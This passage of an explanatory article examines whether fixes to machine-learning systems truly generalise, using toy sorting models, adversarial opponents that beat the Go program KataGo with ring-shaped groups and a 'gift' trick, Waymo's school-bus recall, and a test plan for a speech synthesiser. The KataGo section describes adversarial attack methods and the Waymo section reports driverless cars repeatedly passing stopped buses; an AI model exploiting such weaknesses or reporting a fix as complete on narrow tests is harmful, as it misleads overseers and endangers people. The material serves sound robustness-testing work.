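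Lee and colleagues suggest that repeated hard examples had displaced varied ones. There are only five ways to write one symbol six times, so generating thousands of such examples produces mostly duplicates, which take the place of different inputs in a dataset of fixed size. When the team kept a varied set of ordinary inputs alongside the hard ones, the average fell back almost to its original value.

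That fits the explanation, but the other rows fit it less well. If displacement were the whole cause, 45% of high-count examples should do more harm than 15%, but in these runs it did less. The runs vary so much that the order of the averages may be due to chance. No recipe beat ordinary training on average.

The sorting model in the fifth row was the only one of about 30 retrained models with no failures. The team checked it on every legal input, so it does sort correctly within those limits, no matter how many attempts came before it. Testing only a sample of inputs would not give that assurance. A model that fails on 11 of 19,530 inputs has about a 32% chance of passing a random test of 2,000. If a developer trained 30 such models, about ten would get a perfect score despite their failures.

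Testing every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, before counting different voices or whole sentences. Lee and colleagues also tried a solver, a program that looks for failures by logical reasoning instead of running each input. On a related counting task, it needed about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and hadn't finished after eight hours at length eight. The toy tasks also differ from speech in having exact rules, and the team retrained whole models, whereas a developer patching a speech system usually starts with a model that is already trained. The fourfold increase in failures therefore doesn't predict what would happen in a speech synthesiser, but a developer who tested only the five targeted inputs would have missed it and reported complete success.

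### Searching again after the fix

When there are too many inputs to list, a tester can search for failures instead. The methods that find failures before a fix also work afterwards, as long as the tester runs a new search rather than just replaying the old cases. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an opponent trained only to beat KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the opponent. It gets KataGo to build a group of stones that closes into a ring. KataGo misjudges the fight between the ring and the stones inside it, and loses the ring. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and rings rarely come up in those games.

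In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped later versions from losing to the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained that opponent further against the repaired KataGo. This raised its win rate from zero to as much as 92%, and took 8% as much computing power as the defence had.

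The team also tried a more thorough repair. For nine rounds they alternately trained KataGo against the latest opponent and trained the opponent to beat the new KataGo. At normal levels of search, the final version beat all the opponents it had trained against. The table shows how both repairs did against opponents that were new to them. The third column gives the number of positions KataGo examined before each move, and 64 is already enough for superhuman play:

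| Version of KataGo | New opponent | Positions examined | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Builds a different ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Uses a new "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with positions from both of those attacks added | Builds a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Next in the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
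| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

Most of the new opponents still used rings, but varied the ring's size, its place on the board or the stones inside it. People find these differences slight and can defend against one version about as easily as another. KataGo's repair kept working in new games against the same opponent (context transfer), but it transferred poorly to other rings. A different network design did not help either. A transformer that the team trained to a professional level lost 78% of its games to a ring-building opponent.

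The last row shows that the repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The win rates are worst cases, because each opponent could query KataGo's network without limit while learning to beat it. They don't measure how often KataGo loses in ordinary play, just as a search for names that a synthesiser gets wrong wouldn't show how common those names are.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the 2024 study, KataGo's developer explained why the fix generalises so poorly. Ring fights differ in the size of the ring, the empty space each group encloses, the number of free points around it and many other features, which combine into a vast number of cases. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play covers them well. Too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary fights carries over to ring fights, and ring fights are too rare in its games for it to learn them separately.

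The "gift" trick has a simpler cause. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a shape where doing so is harmless in almost every game. The gift is disastrous only when a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevents KataGo from recapturing. The developer found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change with the version of the rule in force. The network had apparently learned the usual outcome but not the exception, much as a recogniser writes "Lawrence" for "Lorenz".

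In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that adding more ring positions by hand had since corrected the vast majority of those that KataGo used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of features will always be missing from the examples. He notes that a person can often grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need a great many.

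In August 2026 the main training run began switching to transformer networks. According to KataGo's training log, these are stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks, but the log includes no test against ring attacks. The 2024 transformer had the same weakness, so the change of design alone is unlikely to fix it. Testing this would require training new opponents against the new networks.

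### Waymo's update for school buses

Some fixes face their hardest test once they are in use. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. In one, a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo identified a software fault that had contributed to the problem and finished updating its cars by 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

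Waymo also reported the update as a recall, which for a fleet like this means filing a formal notice with the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. It states that no car had a collision while passing a stopped bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

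The Austin district soon wrote that the updates were clearly not working as intended, in a letter quoted by Government Technology. By 1 December its count had reached 20, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA's reason was that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

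The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in use for about three months, and about a year passed between the update and the inquiry. Even if the update had halved the weekly number of incidents, most would still have come after it. But if the incidents stopped when the citations did, the later ones all fell within about four months, and the weekly number cannot have dropped by much more than a third. This estimate is rough because the fleet was growing and the publicity probably led more people to report violations.

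Peña's comparison with human drivers is hard to assess because the statement did not give the number of stopped buses the cars had met, and it came less than three weeks after the update was complete. If human drivers illegally pass one stopped bus in 1,000 (an invented figure), then by the $3/n$ rule Waymo's cars would have to meet about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation to show that they do better. The absence of citations since March is hard to assess for the same reason, and those months include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

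Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's safety claim. These figures date from December 2025, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

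The good injury record and the poor behaviour around buses can both be real. Austin had about 1.5 bus violations a week, but none injured anybody, so they did not appear in the injury figures. The bus fix could have failed completely without changing those figures, just as a recogniser can miss every surname and still have a low word error rate.

In April 2026 Waymo issued another recall, for 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that on faster roads the cars could slow down for standing water and then fail to stop. On the day of the first incident, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps. These changes keep the cars away from many floods but don't make them better at handling one.

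This fault looks like the one with the buses, where the cars slowed or stopped at first and then drove on, though the causes may be unrelated. A tester could still have checked whether the bus fix had transferred by trying other situations in which a car has to stop and stay stopped, such as a flooded road.

### A test for the next fix

Suppose a speech synthesiser mispronounces Italian surnames with "gn", and a developer has recordings of 160 such names, each in 20 sentences. If the developer trains on a random four fifths of the recordings and tests on the rest, almost every name will occur in both parts. The test will measure only whether the fix works for the same names in new sentences. To learn whether it works for other names, the developer has to keep all recordings of some names out of training and test on those, as Zhou and colleagues did with street names.

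Choosing the 100 test names at random matters too. If the fix contained the famous names and the test the obscure ones, a poor result might only reflect how obscure the test names were. With 60 names in the fix, the complete test could look like this:

| Test inputs | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The 60 names from the fix, in new sentences and voices | The fix does not carry over to new contexts |
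| The other 100 Italian names with "gn" | The fix does not transfer to related inputs |
| 100 names with a hard g, such as "Wagner" | The correction has spread too far |
| 3,000 ordinary sentences that were right before | The fix has caused a regression |

The system also has to be tested on the same inputs before the fix. If it already pronounced 40 of the 100 held-out names correctly, a score of 45 after the fix is only five more, but a reader who saw only the second score might credit the fix with all 45. When Lee and colleagues retrained a model on a third task, ranking values by frequency, the share of completely correct answers rose from 16% to 58%. But they had also changed the test inputs, the amount of training data and the size of the model, and they point out that the comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the new examples.

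New errors and corrected errors need separate counts, and checking for new errors requires a larger test set. If all 100 held-out names come out right, up to 3% of such names could still fail, which is probably good enough when nearly all of them failed before. On ordinary speech, a 3% rate of new errors would be far too high. If 3,000 ordinary sentences produce no new errors, the upper limit on that rate falls to 0.1%.

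Any fix that involves training needs several runs, because the results depend partly on chance factors such as the order of the examples. In the sorting task, five runs of ordinary training left between 4 and 20 failures. A developer who started with the worst run, applied a useless fix and retrained once could easily see the failures fall by half. The spread was far larger on a harder counting task, where five runs of a single recipe by Lee and colleagues ended with between 32% and 100% of answers completely correct.

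Fine-tuning from the same finished weights probably varies less than training from scratch, but only repeated runs can show how much. Five runs with the Italian names and five with the same amount of ordinary speech would separate the effect of the names from the effect of further training. The developer should report all ten. If the developer puts only the best one into the product, it should be tested on a new set of names, because the old set was used to choose it. A dictionary entry involves no training, so it needs no repeats, but the developer should still test it with plurals, possessives and capitals.

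A colleague who hasn't seen the 160 names could then look for others that still fail, as the new opponents did with KataGo. Any names found this way can go into the next fix, but then they can't be used to test it. Once the synthesiser is in use, the developer should record how often Italian names come up and how often it gets them wrong. Otherwise, a month without complaints could mean either that the fix works or that hardly anyone with such a name called.
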